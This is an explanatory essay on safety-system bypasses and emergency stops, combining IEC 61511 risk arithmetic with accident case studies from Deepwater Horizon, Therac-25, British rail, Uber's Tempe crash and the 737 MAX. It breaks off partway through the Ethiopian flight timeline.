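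Safety engineers can assume that an ordinary alarm reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, and that figure is not necessarily based on measurement. HSE's guidance on alarm responses expressly leaves open how reliable an operator is at any particular task. An alarm that sounds among dozens of nuisance alarms may reduce risk by much less, even if the plant's safety documents use the full factor of 10.

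According to Derbyshire, the 2016 edition also limits a plant to claiming at most two layers of protection from an ordinary control system against the same accident, and only one if a fault in that system started the trouble. A control computer that crashes with the inlet valve open might also fail to sound the high-level alarm.

### What a bypass does to the risk

Suppose a tank would overfill once in ten years if no person or device intervened. As before, the alarm response fails one time in ten and the automatic stop fails one time in a hundred, which puts the stop at the top of the lowest of the standard's four reliability grades. If both are in place and fail independently, the accident rate is the once-in-ten-years rate multiplied by the two failure rates. The figures are illustrative, but the once-in-ten-years rate is the same as in Deshpande's gasoline example.

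| Protection available | Calculation | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm response and automatic stop | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm response only, stop permanently bypassed | 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Both, with the stop bypassed 2% of the time | 0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.01 | about 0.0003 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The permanent bypass raises the rate from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 100. A bypass for 2% of the time triples the risk compared with no bypass, and two thirds of the year's risk then falls during the bypass. That 2% is about a week a year, or three bypasses that each run to Port Arthur's 60-hour limit.

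The same arithmetic gives a value for the manual stop. Suppose the operator can't act during the week of the bypass either, perhaps because the technician has also disabled the manual button. The annual rate is then

0.98 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0021

or about seven times higher than if the operator could still act. This is a good reason to want the clause on manual shutdown to be a firm requirement.

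Compensating measures can recover most of the lost protection. If a second person watches a separate gauge, has a separate way to close the valve, and also fails one time in ten, the rate during the bypass falls from 0.01 to 0.001. Averaged over the year, the risk is about 0.00012, hardly above normal. This would still fail the strict test of the 2003 edition, because the tank is ten times as dangerous as usual during that week. I think the strict test is the better guide for the people on shift, because they are exposed to that week's risk rather than the year's average.

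These figures assume that trouble is no more likely during a bypass than at any other time, which is doubtful for start-ups, when crews are filling equipment and changing flows. If demands came five times as often during the bypassed week, the annual rate would be about 0.0011 instead of 0.0003. A three-week wait for a spare part would disable the stop for nearly 6% of the year and raise the rate from 0.0003 to about 0.0007.

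People on site get little warning of any of this from experience. If the stop is needed once in ten years on average, a crew could leave it bypassed for three months with a 97.5% chance of never needing it in that time. AIChE warns that bypassing without consequences can give operating and maintenance staff a false sense of security. Bypasses can then last for years. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, a technician said that one of its shutdowns had been bypassed for that long.

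### When the alarm and the stop share a sensor

In TTE's relay circuit the alarm and the stop don't fail independently, because one sensor and one relay serve both. To see the effect, suppose that half of the stop's failures come from its sensor and half from its logic and valve, so that each half fails on 0.005 of demands. If the shared sensor sticks, neither the alarm nor the stop works. If it doesn't stick, an accident requires the operator to miss the alarm and the rest of the stop to fail. The chance that both protections fail is therefore

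0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055

With one demand in ten years, this gives 0.00055 accidents a year, more than five times the rate with separate sensors. Better training would hardly help, because operators can't respond to an alarm that doesn't sound. Even an operator who never missed an alarm would only bring the rate down to 0.0005.

The risk is higher still if the filling program reads the same sensor. A gauge stuck at a low reading makes the program keep filling and also keeps the alarm and the stop from triggering. If the gauge sticks this way once in 50 years, the tank overflows 0.02 times a year, which is 200 times the original rate, without any separate mistake. The Bureau of Indian Standards text forbids using a safety device for ordinary control if the device's failure would cause the situation it is meant to handle, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

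Separate sensors can still fail for the same reason. Designers must consider whether the layers of protection are physically separate, whether they use different technology, and whether one cause, such as plugging, could disable several at once. Two identical floats in the same sticky solvent might jam in the same month, and a technician who misreads the instructions could set both wrongly. A second sensor also lets operators compare readings and investigate when they drift apart, as they do at the Port Arthur refinery. With only one gauge, a stuck reading looks the same as a steady level.

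The 2016 edition relaxed one separation rule and no longer requires each field device to have its own wiring to the logic solver. Derbyshire expects a negligible effect because engineers have generally left this wiring out of their reliability calculations. This suggests that the calculated reliability will stay the same, but damage to a shared cable could still cut off several signals at once. If the system trips when it loses current, a broken wire would shut the plant down rather than leave it unprotected.

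### Emergency stops on machines and in plants

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, is much stricter than IEC 61511. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, so someone has to restart it deliberately. A chemical plant may run for 60 hours with a trip bypassed, but a factory has no comparable allowance for running a press with a broken emergency stop button.

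The difference comes partly from what the devices do. An emergency stop works only if somebody presses it, so ISO 13850 treats it as a backup to guards and other protective devices, not a substitute for them. Surveys find, however, that workers often defeat the guards. The closest equivalent in a chemical plant is the manual shutdown, which IEC 61511 is also meant to keep working during a bypass.

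Even on a machine, stopping can take more than cutting the power. Machinery standards distinguish three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the moving parts immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop with the power on, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the better choice depends on the machine. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after a category 0 stop cuts the power, so a category 1 stop, which uses the motor to brake the blade before cutting power, can make it safe sooner. The emergency stop also must not disable other protection. For example, a magnet holding a heavy workpiece should stay on.

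Perez contrasts a simple stop like the escalator's, which takes effect at once and can itself injure riders, with the sequenced shutdown of a process plant. Cutting the power to a reactor whose chemicals produce their own heat is dangerous, because its cooling pump and stirrer may need to keep running.

Stopping several units together can also create a hazard that none of them would create alone. IEC 61511 requires designers to identify such combinations, and its 2003 edition gives the examples of overloading the emergency storage and several units venting to the flare at once. Suppose a site's flare can safely burn the gas from three units, and a single red button makes eight units vent together. Pressing the button would overwhelm the flare even though each unit worked as designed. Derbyshire cites another example from the 2016 edition, in which closing two gas isolation valves together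 could cause dangerous pressure fluctuations.

Designers therefore define a safe state for each safety function. An operator's shutdown button may start a sequence that takes minutes or hours, so the operator has to press it early enough for the sequence to finish. The operator also needs to know which button applies to which hazard. For the solvent tank, one button that closes one valve may be enough. For a reactor whose bypassed trip would have shut off the feed and opened the cooling water, a button that only shuts off the feed would leave the reactor without that cooling water.

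## Accidents in which people disconnected or cancelled the stop

The rules for bypasses rely on somebody approving each one, recording it and arranging other protection until the stop works again. But crews on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico and a steam locomotive in Wiltshire routinely bypassed automatic stops that interrupted their work. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, left out independent stops that an earlier model had, and let operators resume treatment after many faults by pressing one key.

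### Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, gas and drilling mud surged up the Macondo well and onto the Deepwater Horizon, a rig floating about 40 miles off Louisiana. Two explosions followed. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, and the rig sank two days later. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* covers the explosions and the crew's response, and a second volume by another agency covers the well.

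The officers on the bridge did get a warning. At about 21:50 they felt the rig jolt, and their panel showed gas alarms from the drill floor and from the shale shaker house, where the crew cleaned the mud returning from the well. Someone on the drill floor telephoned to report a problem with the well. The first explosion came immediately afterwards, followed by more gas alarms and then a second, more violent explosion that cut the power.

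The second explosion started in or beside an engine room. The engines drew air through inlets on deck, some about 20 feet from the drill floor. Gas detectors in the inlets raised an alarm on the bridge, but a person had to stop the engines and close the air dampers. One of the officers who saw the alarms had access to the shutdown controls but did not use them. Nobody had trained her to stop the engines when gas appeared or given her a procedure for it.

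The rig's designers had left the decision to stop the engines to a person, so this was not a bypass. They had a reason to do this. The rig had no anchors and held its position over the well with engine-powered thrusters, so if the engines stopped, it could drift and damage the pipe that connected it to the well. The US Coast Guard accepted that the crew had to balance these dangers, and concluded only that an immediate shutdown might have avoided or delayed the explosions in the engine area. Its timeline puts the jolt, the first alarms and both explosions at about 21:50, so an officer without a procedure would have had a minute or so to weigh the risk of drifting against the risk of a gas explosion.

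Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified in July 2010 that the crew also routinely kept a number of gas detectors "inhibited", which meant they still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm. He said this was to stop false alarms from waking people at night. Transocean, which owned the rig, replied that the arrangement was intentional and followed accepted maritime practice, and that the alarms were in good condition, monitored from the bridge and not bypassed. The US Coast Guard sided with Williams, finding that a number of gas detectors were bypassed or out of order at the time of the explosions.

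Konrad (2010) defended the practice in *Critical Alarms*, drawing on his years on ships with similar systems. He wrote that an inhibited detector still sounded the buzzer on the bridge, but the computer did not respond by, for example, setting off the alarm for the whole rig. The two accounts conflict on this point, and the events of the night do not settle it. The bridge certainly received gas alarms, but they may have come from detectors that nobody had inhibited.

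Even by Konrad's account, two people on the bridge had to pass the warning on. The US Coast Guard found that the crew did not sound the general alarm after two gas detectors had gone off, though the rig's procedures required it. After the first explosion, an officer telephoned the shale shaker house to warn anyone inside, but nobody answered. Two of the men who died were last seen there. A general alarm at the first sign of gas might have given them a little more time, but the interval was so short that it might have changed nothing.

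Konrad defends inhibiting on the grounds that automatic responses can also harm people. A computer that reacts to a false reading can shut down propulsion in a storm or close a watertight door on someone walking through it. He thinks a ship with a crew of two dozen may need such automation, whereas the Deepwater Horizon had enough people to watch the panels and act. His argument depends on the watchkeepers acting fast enough to replace the automatic response, but he concedes that the gas came too fast for them to operate every safety system by hand and that the computer would have been quicker. He also mentions a 2008 engine-room fire on another Transocean ship, where the alarms were inhibited and no engineer was in the room.

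The five-year bypass that Williams described was on a different device, the drill-floor control panel for the blowout preventer. The blowout preventer is a set of valves on the seabed that can close the well. The panel's electrical parts could ignite gas, so clean air at slightly raised pressure kept gas out of the enclosure. If the pressure fell, an automatic stop cut the panel's power. Opening the panel's doors triggered the stop, and somebody then had to clear and restart the panel. The crew bypassed the stop to avoid these interruptions. A colleague had told Williams that "the entire fleet runs them in bypass".

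The crew bypassed the stop partly for convenience, but also because each needless trip left them without a panel they might need to close the well. The bypass meant that gas could reach live electrical parts without anything cutting the power. A similar automatic stop seems to have worked that night in a cabin next to the drill floor, where a technician smelled gas and then his lights and monitors went out. The investigators could not establish what ignited either explosion, and they listed several possible sources besides the bypassed panel, so the bypass may have contributed to the disaster or may have made no difference.

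Each of the rig's engines had three separate devices to stop it if it ran too fast, set at 13, 15 and 18% above normal speed. Crew members heard the running engines speed up before the explosions, perhaps because they were taking in gas with the air. Investigators could not find out why the devices had not prevented this, because the engines had sunk with the rig.

The crew still had one manual stop, the emergency disconnect, meant to seal the well and release the rig. After the explosions, the supervisor of the seabed equipment came to the bridge and said he was going to use it. The captain told him to calm down and that they were not disconnecting. The supervisor pressed the button anyway, and the panel showed what looked like a normal sequence, but there was no hydraulic power and the rig stayed attached to the well. About five minutes later, the captain asked another manager for permission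 to disconnect and learned that the supervisor had already tried. The captain had not known that he could order it himself. Settling who was in command would have saved minutes but would not have restored the hydraulic power.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with a beam from an electron accelerator. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that there was never an official investigation. She and Turner worked from publicly available documents and had only partial information on how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, developed the software.

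The machine could treat a patient with electrons, using a weak beam that magnets spread over the treatment area. It could also produce X-rays by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was set for electrons, it hit the patient at nearly full strength.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which keep a machine from running unless its parts are in a safe position. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer moved much of this protection to the software that also ran the treatment. No hospital employee had bypassed anything, and no switch could have restored the missing protection.

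Many of the warnings consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. Some faults caused a "treatment suspend", after which the operator had to reset the machine completely. Others caused a "treatment pause", after which the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", to resume the treatment with the same settings. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset. Faults were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported about 40 on some days, most of them causing doses that were too low. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.

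In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a radiation therapy machine paused a few seconds into a treatment and displayed a reading of no dose. The operator pressed P to continue, and the machine paused again. This repeated until the machine suspended the treatment after the fifth pause. The manufacturer later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 in a normal treatment.

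In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. The software applied the correction to only some of the machine's settings. When she turned on the beam, the machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that the patient had received only a small fraction of the prescribed dose. She pressed P to continue, and the beam hit the patient a second time as he tried to get up. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was not working, so the operator could not see or hear him. He died of the overdose five months later.

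A manual stop would not have prevented the first dose. Simulations after the accident suggested that such an overdose took less than a second. The machine then stopped, and the operator could have left it that way. But the display showed an underdose, and resuming treatment is a sensible response to that. One quick press of the P key cleared the warning and let the machine continue, much like the acknowledgement button in a train cab. Unlike a train driver, who can look out for a signal, the Tyler operator had nothing to check the display against.

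The manufacturer's first repair did not address the cause. After the Hamilton accident, its engineers could not reproduce the fault but suspected a turntable switch. They modified the machines and claimed the change made them at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner report that a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had its machine modified in September 1985 and that the machine overdosed a woman that December. Her skin reddened in stripes, and the hospital continued to treat her on the same machine. Nobody acknowledged a malfunction until later accidents had explained it.

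Later repairs restored some of the independent protection. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an inspection found no faulty paths in the software that selected the beam's energy and spread it over the patient. But the code was so complex and the time so limited that the inspectors could have little confidence in this result, and the manufacturer began fitting interlocks that did not depend on the computer. It also made dose faults trigger a suspend instead of a pause, so operators could no longer continue by pressing one key.

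After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found that the Therac-20's software contained the same error that had been fatal on the Therac-25. Students there had been typing unusual sequences of settings and blowing the Therac-20's fuses, but no patient had received an overdose, because the hardware stopped the beam. The two models differed in other ways, but this comparison is still better evidence for an independent stop than the overdoses alone.

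Leveson and Turner warn against treating the case mainly as one of programming errors. They write that most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in specifying what the software should do, such as overlooking a situation. An independent stop can protect against these mistakes too, provided its designers did not overlook the same situation. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Such a backup may fail along with the system it is supposed to stop.

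### Southall, Ladbroke Grove and a stronger stop

British trains had a control similar to the P key long before the Therac-25. When the Automatic Warning System (AWS) horn sounds, the driver can press a button to acknowledge it and prevent automatic braking. Two collisions on the line into London Paddington showed different weaknesses in this arrangement.

At Southall in September 1997, an express passed two caution signals without slowing, braked too late for a red one and hit a freight train. Seven people died. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) in the driver's cab was out of use, so he received neither its warning horn nor its automatic braking. The train also had a more capable system that continuously supervises speed, but it was switched off. The driver could still brake, and did once he saw the red signal.

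At Ladbroke Grove in October 1999, a commuter train with a working Automatic Warning System (AWS) passed a red signal and collided almost head-on with an express, killing 31 people. The driver had pressed a button to acknowledge the horn for the red signal and kept going. The horn was the same for yellow and red signals, and low sun and a poor view of the signal may have led him to think he could proceed. The accident showed that even a working AWS could not stop a train whose driver had misread a signal and pressed the button, so keeping the system in working order, a lesson that could be drawn from the first accident, was not enough to prevent such collisions.

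The railway responded with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which operators began fitting to trains in 2002. Transmitters between the rails detect a train that passes a red signal, and at some signals they also detect one approaching too fast. In either case the system applies the brakes without sounding a horn first, so the driver cannot cancel them beforehand. After the driver presses the acknowledgement button, the brakes stay on for another 59 seconds. A driver can override the system at a red signal only with the signaller's permission to pass it.

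According to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report on Wootton Bassett, a joint inquiry in 2001 had expected TPWS to cut the number of trains passing red signals by about two thirds. The number fell from over 500 a year in the late 1990s to fewer than 300 in 2014/15, and the estimated risk from such events almost halved between 2003 and 2006. The railway's safety body attributed the decline partly to better driving practices.

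The new system also changed the old one, because the two shared a control unit. Drivers had been able to cancel AWS braking at any time, but now it too lasted 59 seconds after they acknowledged it. From 2008 the rules also required them to stop the train and call the signaller. Pressing the button late had previously caused only a moment's braking, but it could now delay other trains.

### Wootton Bassett

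The steam locomotive Tangmere, built in 1947, was restored with modern safety equipment, including AWS and TPWS, two systems that warn the driver and can apply the brakes. One valve shut down both systems, which silenced the warnings and applied the brakes. A second valve, the isolating cock, kept the systems from applying the brakes. Crews were supposed to open it only along with the first valve, for example when another engine was towing Tangmere. If they opened it alone, the horn and lights still worked as normal, but the systems could no longer stop the train.

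The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs what happened on 7 March 2015 largely from the locomotive's data recorder. At about 17:24 the 13-coach train was travelling at 59 mph when the horn sounded for a temporary speed limit of 85 mph. The train was not allowed to exceed 75 mph anyway, so the driver only had to press the button. He took 4.1 seconds, longer than the 2.7 or so that the system allowed, and the brakes came on.

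The driver signalled to the fireman, who crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The braking ended about 12 seconds after it began, having slowed the train by 8 mph. During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, and the driver acknowledged it within half a second. He thought both warnings were for the speed limit. He was concentrating on ending the braking and never saw the signal.

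The next signal was red. The train passed a TPWS sensor on the approach at 53 mph, where the limit was 45, and the system correctly sent a command to brake, but the brakes did not apply because the cock was still open. The driver saw the red signal and braked 220 to 230 metres before it. The train stopped 550 metres beyond the signal, across the junction, and nobody was hurt. A passenger train had gone through the junction 44 seconds before Tangmere passed the signal.

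The driver's own brake worked throughout, but he learned too late that he needed it. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch calculated that with TPWS working, the train would still have passed the signal, but by only about 420 metres. The line that the passenger train had used joined the junction about 470 metres beyond the signal. Stopping 130 metres sooner would have removed any possibility of a collision with that train.

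Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that opening the cock to cancel an AWS brake demand also disabled TPWS. Both systems applied the brakes through the same valve. The crew thought they were dealing with one unwanted brake application, but they also removed the protection against their next mistake. TPWS could still have acted at the red signal if the fireman had closed the cock again straight away. He closed it only after the train had stopped, while the driver was on the radio to the signaller.

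They wanted to avoid a delay, because a heavy steam train takes time to get moving again and other trains would have had to wait. The driver knew the rule required him to stop, and had answered questions about it correctly in his last test. The horn was also hard to hear. It produced 90 to 95 decibels, while noise in a comparable cab reached 91, and railway guidance recommends that alarms be at least 15 to 25 decibels louder than their surroundings. Steam and smoke were blocking the windscreen, so the driver had his head out of the side window, where he was even less likely to notice the horn or the flashing light. The engineer who checked the design when the system was installed noted that the horn might not be loud enough in some conditions, but passed it as compliant.

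When drivers missed warnings, the brakes came on, and crews found a quick way to get round the braking. Recorder data existed for only three earlier days of main-line running, and on two of them a crew had used the cock to get round AWS braking. Witnesses' estimates of how often this happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years. On the day of the incident, an earlier crew had done it twice in a depot.

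Several checks could have exposed the habit. The cock was supposed to have a seal that would show if someone had opened it, but most crew members said they had never seen one. The recorder channel that monitored the cock had not worked for almost 11 months. The operator, West Coast Railways, did not routinely examine recorder data, and it no longer sent an inspector on every steam journey. Engineers had accepted having the cock within a crew member's reach partly because they expected it to be sealed and an inspector to be in the cab.

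In October 2015, after the incident, a fireman working for the same company bypassed a TPWS brake demand on another locomotive near Doncaster to save time. The rail regulator banned the company from the main line in February 2016 because of continued safety concerns, and lifted the ban in late March, according to Rail Technology Magazine.

### What accident reports can and cannot establish

At Wootton Bassett, the recorder shows that TPWS demanded braking, the open cock explains why the demand had no effect, and the braking calculation shows how much difference that made. On the Deepwater Horizon, where the physical evidence sank, the bypassed panel remains one possible cause among several.

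Reports are much worse at showing how dangerous bypasses are in general, because investigators rarely examine days on which nothing went wrong. Suppose that they study ten accidents and find a bypass in eight. If crews use a bypass on 80% of all journeys, it makes no difference to the accident rate. If they use it on 8% of journeys, the rate with a bypass is

(8 ÷ 0.08) ÷ (2 ÷ 0.92) = 46

times the rate without one. The accident reports would look the same in both cases. If Williams's colleague was right that the entire fleet ran its panels in bypass, then many rigs did so for years without exploding. This does not make the practice safe, but it does mean that the explosion alone cannot tell anyone how much the bypass raised the risk.

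The three recorded days on Tangmere provide rare evidence of bypasses that did no harm, but they are a poor sample. The company did not know why the data for those days had been saved, and someone may have saved them because of a concern about the crew. Counts of accidents can also be too low. In Yakima, the hospital did not recognise the patient's injury as an overdose and continued her treatment. Without the later accidents, her overdose might never have been recorded.

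Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the decisions that led to it. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. A reader who knows that the Deepwater Horizon exploded will easily conclude that the officer should have stopped the engines. If she had stopped them for a small leak, and the rig had then drifted and torn its connection to the well, the same reader might have blamed her for overreacting.

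One protection is to judge people by what they could see at the time. The Tyler operator saw an underdose reading and a message she had no way to interpret, so it is hard to fault her for pressing P. The Tangmere crew's case is different because the driver knew before he set out that he had to stop after AWS braking. The rule was just as clear on the days when crews ignored it and nothing happened.

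## Accidents in which the design left the operator no usable warning or stop

Unlike the crew of Tangmere, who opened the isolating cock themselves, the operators of a self-driving test car in Arizona in 2018 and of two Boeing airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 had disabled nothing before the trouble began. They had controls that could stop the automation, but the car's warning came too late to act on, and the pilots had to work out which control to use while several alarms pointed to other problems.

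### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and video of the person at the wheel, so its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually complete account of the last few seconds.

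The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, had instructions to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She could take control instantly by steering, braking or accelerating.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The operator looks down |
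| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The software finds an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision that steering can no longer avoid, and suppresses braking |
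| About 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The operator brakes |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

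Uber deliberately built in the one-second suppression to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. If avoiding a collision required very hard or very abrupt braking, the software withheld the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded when it began, so she would have had to notice the hazard herself to know that the car was leaving it to her.

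After the one-second delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gently. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The time budget used for the solvent tank can be calculated here as a distance. Based on the NTSB's speeds and the braking that police measured at the site, the car was about 3.5 metres from the woman when the alert sounded and needed about 18 metres to stop, so nobody could have used that warning. Sounding the alert at the start of the suppression would not have been enough either, because the car was then about 22 metres away and needed almost 21 to stop. The operator would have had less than a tenth of a second to react.

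The software could have braked without waiting for anyone to react, but removing the suppression would have achieved little by itself. Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. At 5 metres per second squared for each second, reaching the maximum of 7 took

7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds

which was more than the 1.2 seconds left. On a rough calculation, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash Uber raised the limit to 20, and the same calculation then gives about 23 mph, a speed at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive. The false alarms that worried Uber had shaped several parts of the braking system, and the suppression was only the most conspicuous.

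### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's conversion switched both off whenever the self-driving system was on, so the bypass was part of the design. Uber did this because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

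Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying how the woman walked. Its warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving a driver little more than a second to react and still stop. The automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. They prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 simulations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

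Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo systems switched on. It had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. So the incompatibility was real, but Uber and Volvo fixed it within nine months. Uber also removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in false emergency braking. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 before the crash, so this doesn't show that the original worry about false braking was baseless.

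In process-plant terms, Uber bypassed an automatic shutdown and relied on the operator to compensate. This might have been defensible if Uber had made sure she was watching.

### Who was responsible

An operator watching the road would not have needed a warning. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond. Street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. But the operator's phone was streaming a television programme, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, including 23 glances in the last three minutes.

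One of the operator's earlier glances had lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her distraction looks like learned carelessness. NTSB called it a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means much the same thing. NTSB also called watching a phone, which Uber had forbidden, a deliberate choice.

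Uber had made the habit easier to form. Until the autumn of 2017 each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. After a tablet made the logging simpler, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. An inward-facing camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and when they did it was usually because somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, and it kept no record of how many checks found nothing, so the rate of phone use is unknown.

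The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. These findings do not assign legal liability.

The criminal law divided responsibility much less evenly. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Critics have called the case an example of a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. Vasquez broke a rule she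 knew, and so lost the seconds in which she could have braked. But Uber had removed the second person and disabled the car's own emergency braking, and it had cameras that could have shown it what she was doing.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

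The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail whose angle sets the aircraft's balance, or trim. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser with electric switches under their thumbs. MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed that the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

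On the Lion Air aircraft, mechanics had recently installed a faulty sensor. According to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, this sensor was the only source of data for an automatic system that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots. On the previous flight, which had similar trouble, the crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the trim by hand with a wheel, as KNKT's *Preliminary Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2018) describes. Their entry in the aircraft's log was incomplete, the fault remained, and the next crew took off without knowing what had worked.

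An alert might have interrupted this sequence of events. Boeing had intended every MAX to show one when the two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, it appeared only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Most airlines had not bought the display, and neither aircraft that crashed had it. The missing alert probably mattered most on the ground in Jakarta, where it would have directed mechanics to the sensor. In the air, the pilots could already see that their instruments disagreed, and the alert would have given them no information about MCAS.

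### Six minutes in Ethiopia

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines how crews should respond to repeated nose-down trim, so the Ethiopian pilots had information the Lion Air crew had lacked. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes what they did with it. The stabiliser's position runs from 0 units (fully nose down) to 17 (fully nose up), and 4 is neutral.

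| Time (UTC) | Stabiliser (units) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | 5.6 | Just after take-off the left sensor fails and soon reads 74.5°, against about 15° on the right. The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall |
| 05:39:23 | 5.6 to 4.6 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and lowers the nose because of the false reading |
| 05:39:56 | 4.6 | The autopilot disconnects |
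| 05:40:00 | 4.6 to 2.1 | MCAS trims nose down for 9 seconds |
| 05:40:14 | 2.1 to 2.3 | The captain trims nose up for 2 seconds |
| 05:40:22 | below 2.3 | MCAS trims nose down again |
| 05:40:28 | back to 2.3 | The captain trims nose up for 9 seconds, cutting MCAS short |
| 05:40:38 | 2.3 | The crew switches off the electric trim |
| 05:40:43 | 2.3 | MCAS sends a third command, and the stabiliser does not move |
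| 05:43:11 | about 2.3 | The electric trim is on again |
| 05:43:21 | 2.3 to 1.0 | MCAS trims nose down for 5 seconds |
| 05:43:44 | – | The recorders stop |

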